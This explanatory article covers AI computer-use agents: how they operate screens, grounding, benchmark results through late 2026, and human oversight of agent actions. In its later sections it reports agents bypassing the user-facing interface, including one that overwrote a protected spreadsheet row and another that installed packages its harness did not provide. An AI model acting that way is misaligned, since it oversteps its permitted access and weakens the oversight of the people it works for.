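# Why AI Models Learned to Reason Before They Could Operate Screens, and What This Means for Human Oversight

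## What operating a screen requires of an AI model

In 2025 the strongest AI models solved hard problems in mathematics and code but failed at chores such as filling in a form, dragging a scrollbar or closing a pop-up. For people, the difficulty is reversed, since nearly anyone who works at a computer can close a pop-up but very few can prove a theorem. Roboticists call this kind of reversal Moravec's paradox. The gap narrowed a great deal during 2026, but it remains open on long workflows and on tasks that need tight timing. It matters for safety because how well an agent operates a screen affects what kinds of damage it can do and what chances a person has to step in.

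A computer-use agent is an AI model that can read a computer's screen and issue clicks, keystrokes and other actions. It works with the same windows, buttons, menus and fields that people use, which together make up the graphical user interface, or GUI.

### One small task, step by step

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which an agent works on a real operating system. The system runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. In its review of the benchmark, the research group Epoch AI picked out one task that begins with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program much like PowerPoint. The instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

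A person would need a few seconds to do this. An agent repeats an observe-think-act loop, in which it takes a screenshot, decides what to do, acts, and takes another screenshot. The table illustrates one possible run, with a ten-slide file and made-up coordinates.

| Step | What the model receives | What it decides | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction, and a screenshot with slide 1 in the middle and thumbnails of slides 1 to 6 in a pane on the left | The last two slides are out of view, so scroll the pane | `moveTo(130, 600)`, `scroll(-200)` |
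| 2 | A screenshot with thumbnails of slides 5 to 10 | Select slides 9 and 10 together | `click(130, 770)`, `keyDown('shift')`, `click(130, 910)`, `keyUp('shift')` |
| 3 | A screenshot with both thumbnails highlighted | Copy the pair and paste it | `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`, `hotkey('ctrl', 'v')` |
| 4 | A screenshot with twelve slides, the copies at the end | The task is complete | `DONE` |

The model operates a computer only by producing text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into mouse and keyboard events and sends back the next screenshot. The harness also supplies the model's tools, memory and limits. In OSWorld, the text is Python code for a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers connecting its Claude models to a desktop, sets out a more structured format. The model returns a named action such as `left_click`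 with a pair of coordinates, and the developer's program performs it and sends back a short "OK" or a new image. Google's *Computer Use* describes much the same exchange, in which the model receives a request and a screenshot and returns a suggested click or piece of typing.

Researchers write the loop in the notation of sequential decision problems. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes every running process. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, for instance a screenshot of whatever window is in front. From that observation, the instruction *i* and a history *h*ₜ of earlier observations and actions, its policy π (the rule by which it acts) yields the next action:

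*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ )

The "~" means the choice is usually partly random. The action moves the computer to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, the agent receives *o*ₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, note that most research agents take screenshots only after their own actions, a simplification that assumes nothing on the screen can change in between.

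The run ends when the model sends DONE, sends FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or uses up its steps, which Xie and colleagues limited to fifteen. A script then checks the final state of the machine. As Epoch AI points out, it doesn't check how the agent got there, so an agent that opens six wrong menus first gets the same score as one that goes straight to the answer.

### Interface skill and reasoning ability

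Interface skill is the ability to complete a task through a GUI by seeing the state of the screen, choosing an action and carrying it out accurately. Reasoning ability is the ability to solve problems stated in text or symbols, such as mathematics, science questions and code. The two overlap because choosing an action is a form of reasoning, and even in the slide task some steps are hard to assign to one or the other.

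Suppose the agent uses the menus to duplicate a slide. According to LibreOffice's *Duplicate Slide* help page, the command is in the Slide menu. This is knowledge that a model could learn from manuals without ever processing an image. Finding the word "Slide" among the other words along the top of a screenshot is perception, and landing the pointer on it is execution. Researchers use the term grounding for turning an intention, such as "open the Slide menu", into an exact place on the screen. A model can know which menu to open and still be unable to locate it. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had been unable to give coordinates on a screenshot. Those earlier models could already write working code. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of where agents spend their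 time, similarly divides an agent's work into looking up information, planning, grounding, performing the action, taking the screenshot and reflecting on the result.

Knowledge of keyboard shortcuts can also make up for inaccurate clicking. Foote (2020), in *Need a keyboard shortcut to duplicate slide in Impress*, answered a request on LibreOffice's bug tracker by pointing out that Ctrl+C and Ctrl+V already duplicate a slide in the left-hand pane, and that F6 and Tab move between the parts of the window. With this knowledge, an agent can finish the slide task without one accurate click. Anthropic similarly advises developers to prompt its models to use keyboard shortcuts for dropdowns and scrollbars, which may still be hard for the models to operate with the mouse. Such an agent has interface skill by the definition above, because it completes the task through the GUI, but much of that skill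 is knowledge that can be learned from text.

An agent also has to work out what the user's instruction means. LibreOffice's command for duplicating a slide inserts the copy directly after the current slide. An agent that runs it on slide 9 and then on slide 10 leaves a deck that ends 9, 9, 10, 10, while one that copies and pastes the pair gets 9, 10, 9, 10. The user probably wants the pair kept in order, but the request doesn't specify the order. Epoch AI found that many OSWorld instructions required this sort of guess. Its two reviewers disagreed about whether one of them, about aligning text boxes, was fatally ambiguous, and they count reading the user's intent as a separate skill from operating programs. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* points out that an agent that books flights has to know not to buy a ten-thousand-dollar ticket. An agent could make that mistake even if every click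 landed where it aimed, though the mistake might look like trouble using the airline's website.

### What the agent gets to read

Screenshots are the most general kind of input. Most applications have a graphical interface, so an agent that works from pixels can in principle use whatever a person can. But the model has to work out which pixels make up a button, and usually has to give the button's location as coordinates. Small text can also be hard to read, so Anthropic includes a `zoom` action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution.

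The accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on the screen, which operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers and similar aids. *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's guide to its tool for web pages, gives `button "Search" [ref_4]` as an example of a line in the tree. The model can click that button by replying with `ref_4` instead of a position, and the reference still works if the layout shifts. However, the tree often contains nothing useful about a drawing canvas, a video or a window onto a remote computer. Xie and colleagues also found that the raw tree of a desktop ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text, so they cut it down to each element's tag, name, text, position and size.

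On the web, an agent can also read a page's HTML, the code from which the browser builds what people see. Language models are trained on a great deal of HTML, so a model can interpret `<button id="search">` and reply with `click(id=search)`. But Sager and colleagues explain that web developers can omit such labels or use them inconsistently, so an agent that relies on them on one site may fail on the next.

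Developers often mix these inputs. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, supplies both a screenshot and the accessibility tree in most of its experiments. In another method, set-of-marks, the harness draws numbered boxes over the buttons so that the model can pick a button by its number.

Recommendations differ on which input is best. Sager and colleagues argue that versatile agents should work from images, with mouse and keyboard, because visual conventions vary less between programs than the underlying code does. They regard the numbered boxes as a stopgap. Anthropic tells developers to prefer references on any page with a usable tree and to use coordinates elsewhere, partly because reading the tree often costs less than processing a screenshot. Both can be right, because labels can be enough for an agent that works on one well-built website but not for one that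 must work in any program. A test score means little unless the reader knows which input the agent used.

### The route around the screen

An agent can also take the programmatic route, which skips the screen and does the task through code, a command line, files or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). For the slide task, a short script could open the presentation file, add copies of the last two slides and save it. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2025) built a slide-editing agent that takes this route, using structured information about the objects on each slide. They built it because agents that click through the interface are often slow and expensive to run.

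Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window in which people type commands, and that commands and scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. OSWorld's scoring allows models to work this way. On a task to collect contact details from documents into a table, the reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling tabular data, although its harness included no tool for running code.

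Programming is among the things models do best, so an agent that does an office task by writing a script uses its reasoning ability and avoids the interface, where it is weaker. This is a sensible way to do many jobs. But it makes the comparison less clear, because success by script is poor evidence that the agent could have used the interface, and some software can only be operated through its interface.

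However, a model that writes code may still have to use the screen. OpenAI recommends that developers have its GPT-6 Astra model operate computers by writing code, but that code calls a library that operates the interface. If the library moves the mouse, the model still has to look at screenshots and place the pointer accurately. The advantage is that it can combine many actions, with loops and conditions, in a single reply.

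### Three meanings of "lags"

The claim that interface skill lags behind reasoning could mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

If the claim is that agents score below people on the same tasks, much depends on which people are tested. Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Office workers who spend all day in a spreadsheet would presumably score higher.

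Agents may instead be limited to shorter tasks on a screen than in other fields. Task length is measured by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The median OSWorld task took the students just under two minutes. An agent could match them on every such task and still be unable to do a job that takes an afternoon.

The claim may instead be that agents reached a given level of performance later on screens than elsewhere. That can stay true long after any current shortfall is gone. It also requires a common scale for comparing tasks, and it is far from obvious what mathematical task should count as equivalent to duplicating two slides.

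### What oversight means

Oversight is how people direct an agent, notice its errors, and stop or reverse its actions. This is easy in the slide task, where the user names the slides, sees the copies appear in the wrong order, stops the agent and presses undo. Consequential actions are those that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or a submitted form, so people have to notice any error before the agent acts.

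Anthropic advises developers to have a human confirm decisions with real consequences, such as financial transactions and agreeing to terms of service. Under per-action approval, a person must confirm individual actions before they happen. OpenAI offers developers a small demonstration in which an agent fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. The person watching can take control of the browser, hand it back or stop the run. In automated review, a second AI system, rather than a person, checks the proposed actions and can block them.

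How the loop runs affects what a person can catch. An agent that takes a screenshot after every click leaves a gap in which someone can object. Claude models now often return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter, and Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. It advises putting the human check before each action in the batch. A script that edits the file directly leaves even less to watch, because the screen may not change until the work is done.

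## How large the gap was and how far it has closed

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, is the most direct comparison of screen use with mathematics and code. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had already found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. To find out whether software was unusual, its researchers collected nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. They then worked out what time horizon would account for each score, without running any new experiments.

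### One scale for screens and symbols

The calculation uses a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve with which exam designers relate a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance that a model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β). On METR's software tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a term for lucky guesses.

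Suppose an agent has a two-minute horizon. It completes half of all two-minute tasks and about 35% of four-minute tasks. A 96-minute task is 48 times its horizon, or 5.6 doublings. The odds of failure are exp(0.6 × 5.6), about 29 to 1, so the agent succeeds about 3% of the time.

For OSWorld, METR had only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon *h* and the slope β. It assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon at which the predicted average success rate over all the tasks equalled the model's real score. METR took the human times from the OSWorld team's demonstrations and increased them somewhat because people had failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

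On contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On visual computer use, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at a similar rate. METR put the lag at about two years, which is consistent with a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, takes about 23 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take more than three years.

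If two horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The horizon for screen tasks could grow very quickly and still be 50 times shorter than horizons in other fields, so the gap would close only if it grew faster than they did. METR couldn't tell whether that would happen, because it had almost no other fields with such short horizons to compare.

The estimate is also noisy. METR tested its shortcut on its own software tasks, where the true slope was known, and got horizons within a factor of two of the full method. An error of that size would not eliminate a 50-fold gap. But the shortcut is less accurate when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length, and nobody had measured the slope for OSWorld. The public leaderboards also mixed different harnesses and sometimes left out the best models.

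METR found that the models' horizon was about as short on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, as on OSWorld, even though WebArena lets agents read a page's code instead of a screenshot. This suggests that inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the gap.

### Short tasks: from 12% to the high 80s

When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of its 369 tasks, while the students they tested completed 72.4%. Fifteen months later the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains the benchmark, published a repaired version after working through about 300 complaints about changed websites, vague instructions and faulty checking scripts. The best system in the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) scored 60.8%.

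The same results include one of the clearest examples of the gap at its widest. OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, scored between 9.1% and 23.0% when it operated the computer by itself, depending on how many steps it could take. Inside agentic frameworks, which typically pair a planning model with another model that finds things on the screen (grounding), o3 reached 53% and 56%. The frameworks also changed other things, so we can't attribute the whole difference to grounding. Still, o3 could evidently plan many tasks that it could not carry out alone.

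In 2026, scores passed the students' score. In June, R&D World (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified and three Claude models at 85.0% or slightly more. By August, the top system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers now report scores above the human level.

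XLANG Lab carried over the students' 72.4% as the human level for the repaired version without testing people again. People would presumably also do better on tasks with clearer instructions and fairer checks. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, so part of the rise in scores may come from changes to the tasks.

Scores also depend on the harness. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists 79.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in an early report and 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness. A difference of five or six points between two models on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with the models. The rise from 12% to the high 80s is far too large for harness changes to explain. On tasks that take a few minutes, the gap between agents and ordinary users has mostly closed.

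### Long tasks: OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following the rules in a guide, matching receipts in an email account against bank charges, and recovering an employee's details from an old report. Partway through, a new email changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent can settle only by asking the user, played by another AI model.

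Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with its longest thinking setting and a limit of 500 steps, strictly completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Runs cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 came close on partial score, with 49.5%, but strictly completed only 13.0% of tasks.

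Claude Opus 4.8 earned full credit on about a fifth of the tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, so it averaged about 43% on the rest. Most of the failures were therefore not near misses in which the agent forgot a last detail.

Success fell with task length, as METR's formula predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. The formula also allows a rough comparison with the 2025 study. If every task took 96 minutes and the slope were 0.6, a strict completion rate of 20.6% would mean a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's estimates for early 2025 imply a horizon of around two minutes on screen tasks and around 100 minutes on software tasks. By this crude estimate, the screen horizon grew tenfold in fifteen months but was still shorter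 than the software horizon had been at the start.

But some tasks that people finish quickly were still hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as easy for people if it takes them under 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if the average partial score of five models is above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 30%. The team attributes the mismatch to short tasks that require quick timing or looking at the result, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video. It concludes that METR's finding that human time largely predicts difficulty in software tasks applies only partly to computer use.

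This is probably the most quotable result in the paper, but it rests on few tasks. The reported percentages for the three difficulty groups fit a total of 108 only if nine tasks were easy for people, so the 11.1% would be one task out of nine. Some of the five models were also much weaker than the leaders, and the team calls its thresholds illustrative. The result is good evidence that agents can fail at short tasks, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

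### GPT-6 Astra and the scores since

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The increase from 20.6% in June doesn't show how much performance improved over the summer, because the two figures measure different things. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the 72.6% as a partial score on an August revision of the benchmark, covering only the tasks that work without internet access. The closest June figure is the partial score of 54.8%, but it covers the full set of tasks in an older version.

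Fewer strict results are available from after June. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces figures from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1, showing a strict completion rate of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%. That strict rate would be about double the June record, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. The changes had a noticeable effect, since Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 70.2% in OpenAI's, which used the official settings on the offline subset.

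The newest figures come from November, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and they use yet another version, OSWorld 2.1.

| Reported | Model | Version and tasks | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, all 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August revision, with Anthropic's changes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August revision, offline subset | Not given | 72.6% |
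| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline subset | Not given | 89.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline subset | Not given | 87.2% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline subset | Not given | 81.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline subset | Not given | 79.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's score rose seven points between September and November, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 77.9% to 83.5%. Since the models were the same both times, the new version of the benchmark or the way Anthropic ran it must account for much of the change. Claude Fable 5.2 still scores almost six points higher than Fable 5.1 in the same table, so the newer model has improved as well.

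It is harder to say how many tasks Claude Fable 5.2 finishes outright. Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the available credit on tasks it didn't finish. If Fable 5.2 did the same, its partial score of 89.3% would mean that it completed roughly 70% of tasks. If it earned 80% on unfinished tasks, it would have completed fewer than half. Either rate is far above June's 20.6%, but the agent would still get at least one thing wrong in many workflows.

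### Beside the reasoning scores

AI models score close to the maximum on several reasoning tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

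In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 15 points higher on computer use than on Humanity's Last Exam, and the Claude models in June also scored higher on computer use. These scores don't show that the gap has reversed, because a percentage depends on how hard the test's questions are. Any competent office worker could file the expense claim, but few people could answer even a handful of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam.

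Comparing each score with what people find difficult is more informative. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians could not solve, but in September it earned less than three-quarters of the credit on office work that takes a skilled person an hour or two. By that comparison, the gap remained in late 2026, but it had moved from two-minute chores to these longer workflows.

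Comparing them on METR's scale gives a similar answer. By the crude calculation used above, Fable 5.1's strict completion rate of 41.7% corresponds to a horizon of about 65 minutes. The horizon for software tasks had reached 100 minutes by early 2025, so screen use would be at least a year and a half behind. Anthropic's changes to the tasks may have inflated the 65-minute figure, so the real lag could be longer.

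### How much of this is interface skill

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld suggested that an agent can score well without using the screen much, and newer agents often work programmatically instead. According to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models used command-line operations for 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and in 92.0% of tasks.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) tested its own agent on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with and without a command line. The command line added a net 41 successes, or about 17 percentage points, on a benchmark where companies advertise differences of two or three points.

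The 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence of interface skill, because the harness gave the model no separate way to run code. It isn't conclusive, since an agent can open a terminal window on the screen and type commands there.

OSWorld 2.0 has the same difficulty. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort there on code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and the visible interface. The benchmark's safety audit found that in about a third of tasks, agents bypassed the interface that users see. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed tasks because it worked this way. In a purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

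#### A controlled comparison

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two routes in *GUI vs. CLI*. They gave each of 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications to two kinds of agent, with the same goal, starting state and final check. One kind could only look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The other could change things only through "skills", ready-made commands for each application.

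The screen agents did better. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the interface, while the best command-line agent, which ran on the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. A command-line agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 24.3%. *OpenComputer* (2026) also reports better results on the screen across 343 tasks, although its command-line agent was much faster, taking 141 seconds per task against 288 for GPT-5.4 on the screen. The two results are only partly independent, because Zhou and colleagues built their tasks from OpenComputer's.

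This comparison does not show that screens have become easier for models than code, because the researchers barred the command-line agents from writing free-form programs to edit the files, which is what coding models do best. The commands they supplied could also satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. When the researchers added missing commands, using the checking scripts as a guide, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound, since an ordinary user would have no checking script to work from.

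The comparison does show that a 2026 model can complete more than half of a varied set of desktop tasks with only a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots. Zhou and colleagues also read 80 of GPT-5.4's failures on the screen. In 39%, the agent couldn't find or reach the right control. In the other 61%, it got the procedure wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon.

#### Scoring the steps

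*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' progress through a task as well as the final result. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can attempt only after finishing the one before. Human annotators labelled more than 67,000 details of agents' runs, and the researchers used those labels to choose an AI judge for scoring new runs. The judge agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals.

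Claude Opus 4.8 came first, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. The judge also recorded how often each kind of action moved the work forward:

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |

These figures combine aim and judgment, because a click can land where the model intended and still be wrong. But the best models now rarely waste a click, and they are much better at dragging, which was a serious weakness one version earlier. OpenAI's result of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in screenshots, is further evidence of progress. The test involves no files or commands, so a script can't inflate the score.

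MiniMax M3, which anyone can download, scored 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and 10.1% on the tasks that use unfamiliar versions of Linux and unfamiliar desktops. Wang and colleagues suspect that training data contains little besides the standard Ubuntu desktop on which OSWorld runs. If they are right, some of the high OSWorld scores reflect familiarity with one desktop more than a general ability to use computers. The drop was smaller and less consistent among the leading closed models, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the unfamiliar systems.

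#### Wrong verdicts

Some failures recorded by benchmarks are not the agent's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. On OSWorld, they judged 10 of 57 wrong (17.5%). In eight of those, the checking script had rejected a valid solution, and in the other two the task was broken. One task was about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

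Correcting such errors would have mattered more when scores were low. An agent at 60% fails 40% of the tasks, and if 17.5% of those failures were actually successes, its true score would be 67%. At 86%, the same correction adds only about 2.5 points. The proportion may rise as agents improve, though, because broken tasks should make up more of their remaining failures. Epoch AI judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks to have serious errors, so a top score of 90.2% may be close to the highest possible on the benchmark.

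Dong and colleagues examined only failures, but scoring errors can also raise an agent's score. Epoch AI found that the script checking one task, which asked for a spreadsheet to be zoomed out "a little bit", would accept any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

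## Why seeing a screen is hard for a model

In the comparison of screen and command-line agents, GPT-5.4 couldn't find or reach the right control in 39% of its failures on the screen. People rarely have this trouble with a button in plain view, but a model works from a processed copy of a screenshot and usually has to answer with a pair of coordinates.

### From screenshot to coordinates

The first step is resizing, because every model has a limit on the size of the images it can process. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives a limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side for older Claude models. On a 4K monitor, which is 3,840 pixels wide, a toolbar icon might be 24 pixels wide. Shrinking the screenshot to a width of 1,568 pixels would leave the icon about 10 pixels wide.

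The real figure is slightly worse because of the second step, in which software divides the image into square patches. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, and the older models accept at most 1,568 per image. An image of 1,568 by 882 pixels would need 1,792, so Anthropic shrinks the screenshot further, to 1,456 by 819. The icon is now about 9 pixels wide and covers roughly a tenth of a patch's area. It would also fit inside the 14-pixel patches of many earlier systems.

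Newer models have higher limits. The table applies Anthropic's rules, and those that OpenAI publishes for its own models, to the same 4K screenshot.

| Model | Screenshot after resizing | Width of the icon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 1,365 × 768 | 8.5 pixels |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 × 1,152 | 13 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 16 pixels |
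| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, original size | 3,840 × 2,160 | 24 pixels |

GPT-6 Astra divides the full screenshot into 8,160 patches, each 32 pixels on a side, far below its maximum of 30,000 patches. The icon is still smaller than a patch. That alone doesn't stop a model from detecting it, because the model represents each patch as a vector, a long list of numbers that can describe several small things at once. But detail lost in resizing can't be recovered, and an icon shrunk to 9 pixels wide keeps only about a seventh of its original pixels.

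The third step is encoding. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, produces the vector for each patch and adds information from the surrounding patches. Another layer converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside words. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) points out that in most current models the image comes before the question, and each item in the sequence can draw only on earlier ones. The representation of the screen therefore can't depend on which button the user wants, so it has to contain enough information about all of them.

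Finally, the language model writes a position as text, such as "(912, 40)", and the harness scales it up to the real screen. With an older Claude model and a 4K monitor, the harness multiplies both numbers by about 2.6. An error of 5 pixels becomes 13, which is enough for a click aimed at the centre of a 24-pixel icon to miss it.

Scaling errors can also look like poor eyesight. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns developers that an older model shrinks a 1,920-pixel screenshot to 1,456 pixels, not 1,568. If a harness converts coordinates using 1,568, clicks near the right edge will land more than 130 pixels too far left, even if the model located the button correctly.

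*GUI-Actor* (2025) argues that written coordinates are a poor way to point. Nothing in the design of a language model ties the digits it writes to a particular patch, so it has to learn the connection from many examples. Training also usually treats one point as the right answer, although a click anywhere on the button would work. And the model has to give a position in pixels even though it receives the image in patches.

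### Finding the control

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of this skill. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-size screenshot, from 23 applications, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screens, where possible during their normal work, and marked the targets. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot. On a 4K monitor, that is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide, so the 24-pixel icon would be one of the harder cases. At launch, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, clicked inside the target 18.9% of the time.

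Li and colleagues raised OS-Atlas's score to 48.1% without further training by zooming in on parts of the screen. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, suggested which regions probably contained the target, using common knowledge about software (a "new" button is often near "delete"). The system cropped the most likely region and searched again inside it. Once the crop was small enough, OS-Atlas chose a point and GPT-4o checked it. Cropping preserves detail that resizing would remove, but it also removes other buttons that the model might confuse with the target, so we can't credit the whole gain to resolution.

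A separate grounding model can also do the zooming. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes one that narrows its focus in steps and reached 52.8%.

*GUI-Actor* does away with written coordinates. Where the model would normally write numbers, it produces a special marker, and an added component compares the marker's vector *z* with the vector *z*ᵢ of each patch:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*z* · *z*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*z* · *z*ⱼ / √*d*)

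Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and *z* · *z*ᵢ measures how well the two match. The results add up to 1 across the screen, and the agent clicks where they are highest. During training, every patch that overlaps the target counts as correct. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.7% or 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, depending on the underlying model. UI-TARS-72B, which writes coordinates and is about ten times larger, scored 38.1%.

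A patch can be too coarse to locate a tiny target. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) deals with this by having the model point once, zoom in and point again. In *GUI-JEV* (2026), the model picks a patch and then one of 64 cells inside it. If the patch were 28 pixels wide, each cell would be 3.5 pixels wide.

The leading general models have since outscored these early specialised systems. OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 (measured on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards) and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools for cropping or zooming. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both accept a 4K screenshot at full size, so the 16-point difference between them is more likely to come from better training or a better design than from resolution.

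Models did much worse on another test, *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), which gave 19 models 994 instructions that identify a control by its position, such as the one to the right of Save. Each instruction has a twin that changes the relation, for instance from right to left, so that a different control becomes the correct one. No model got more than 32% right. Between 60% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, the click landed on neither of the two controls. When it did land on one, the models usually chose correctly between left and right, above and below, or first and second in a list, so they understood these words but often clicked in the wrong place. They did no better than chance when the instruction depended on whether a control was inside a panel or whether something covered it.

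Marking the two candidates on the screenshot raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%. The increase overstates the benefit, because a model that guesses between two marks will be right half the time. OS-Atlas rose from 10% to 52%, which guessing alone may explain. GPT-5's 87% is too high for that, so the model could evidently tell the two controls apart once it no longer had to find them.

The low scores are also partly due to the set-up. Jahin and Parvez shrank large screenshots before sending them to the commercial models, to about 1,024 pixels on the longer side for OpenAI's, and the strongest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.7. Their results probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026. Still, OpenAI warns in its guide that its models struggle with precise localization, such as reading chess positions, and Anthropic calls Claude's coordinates approximate.

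### Recognising what has changed

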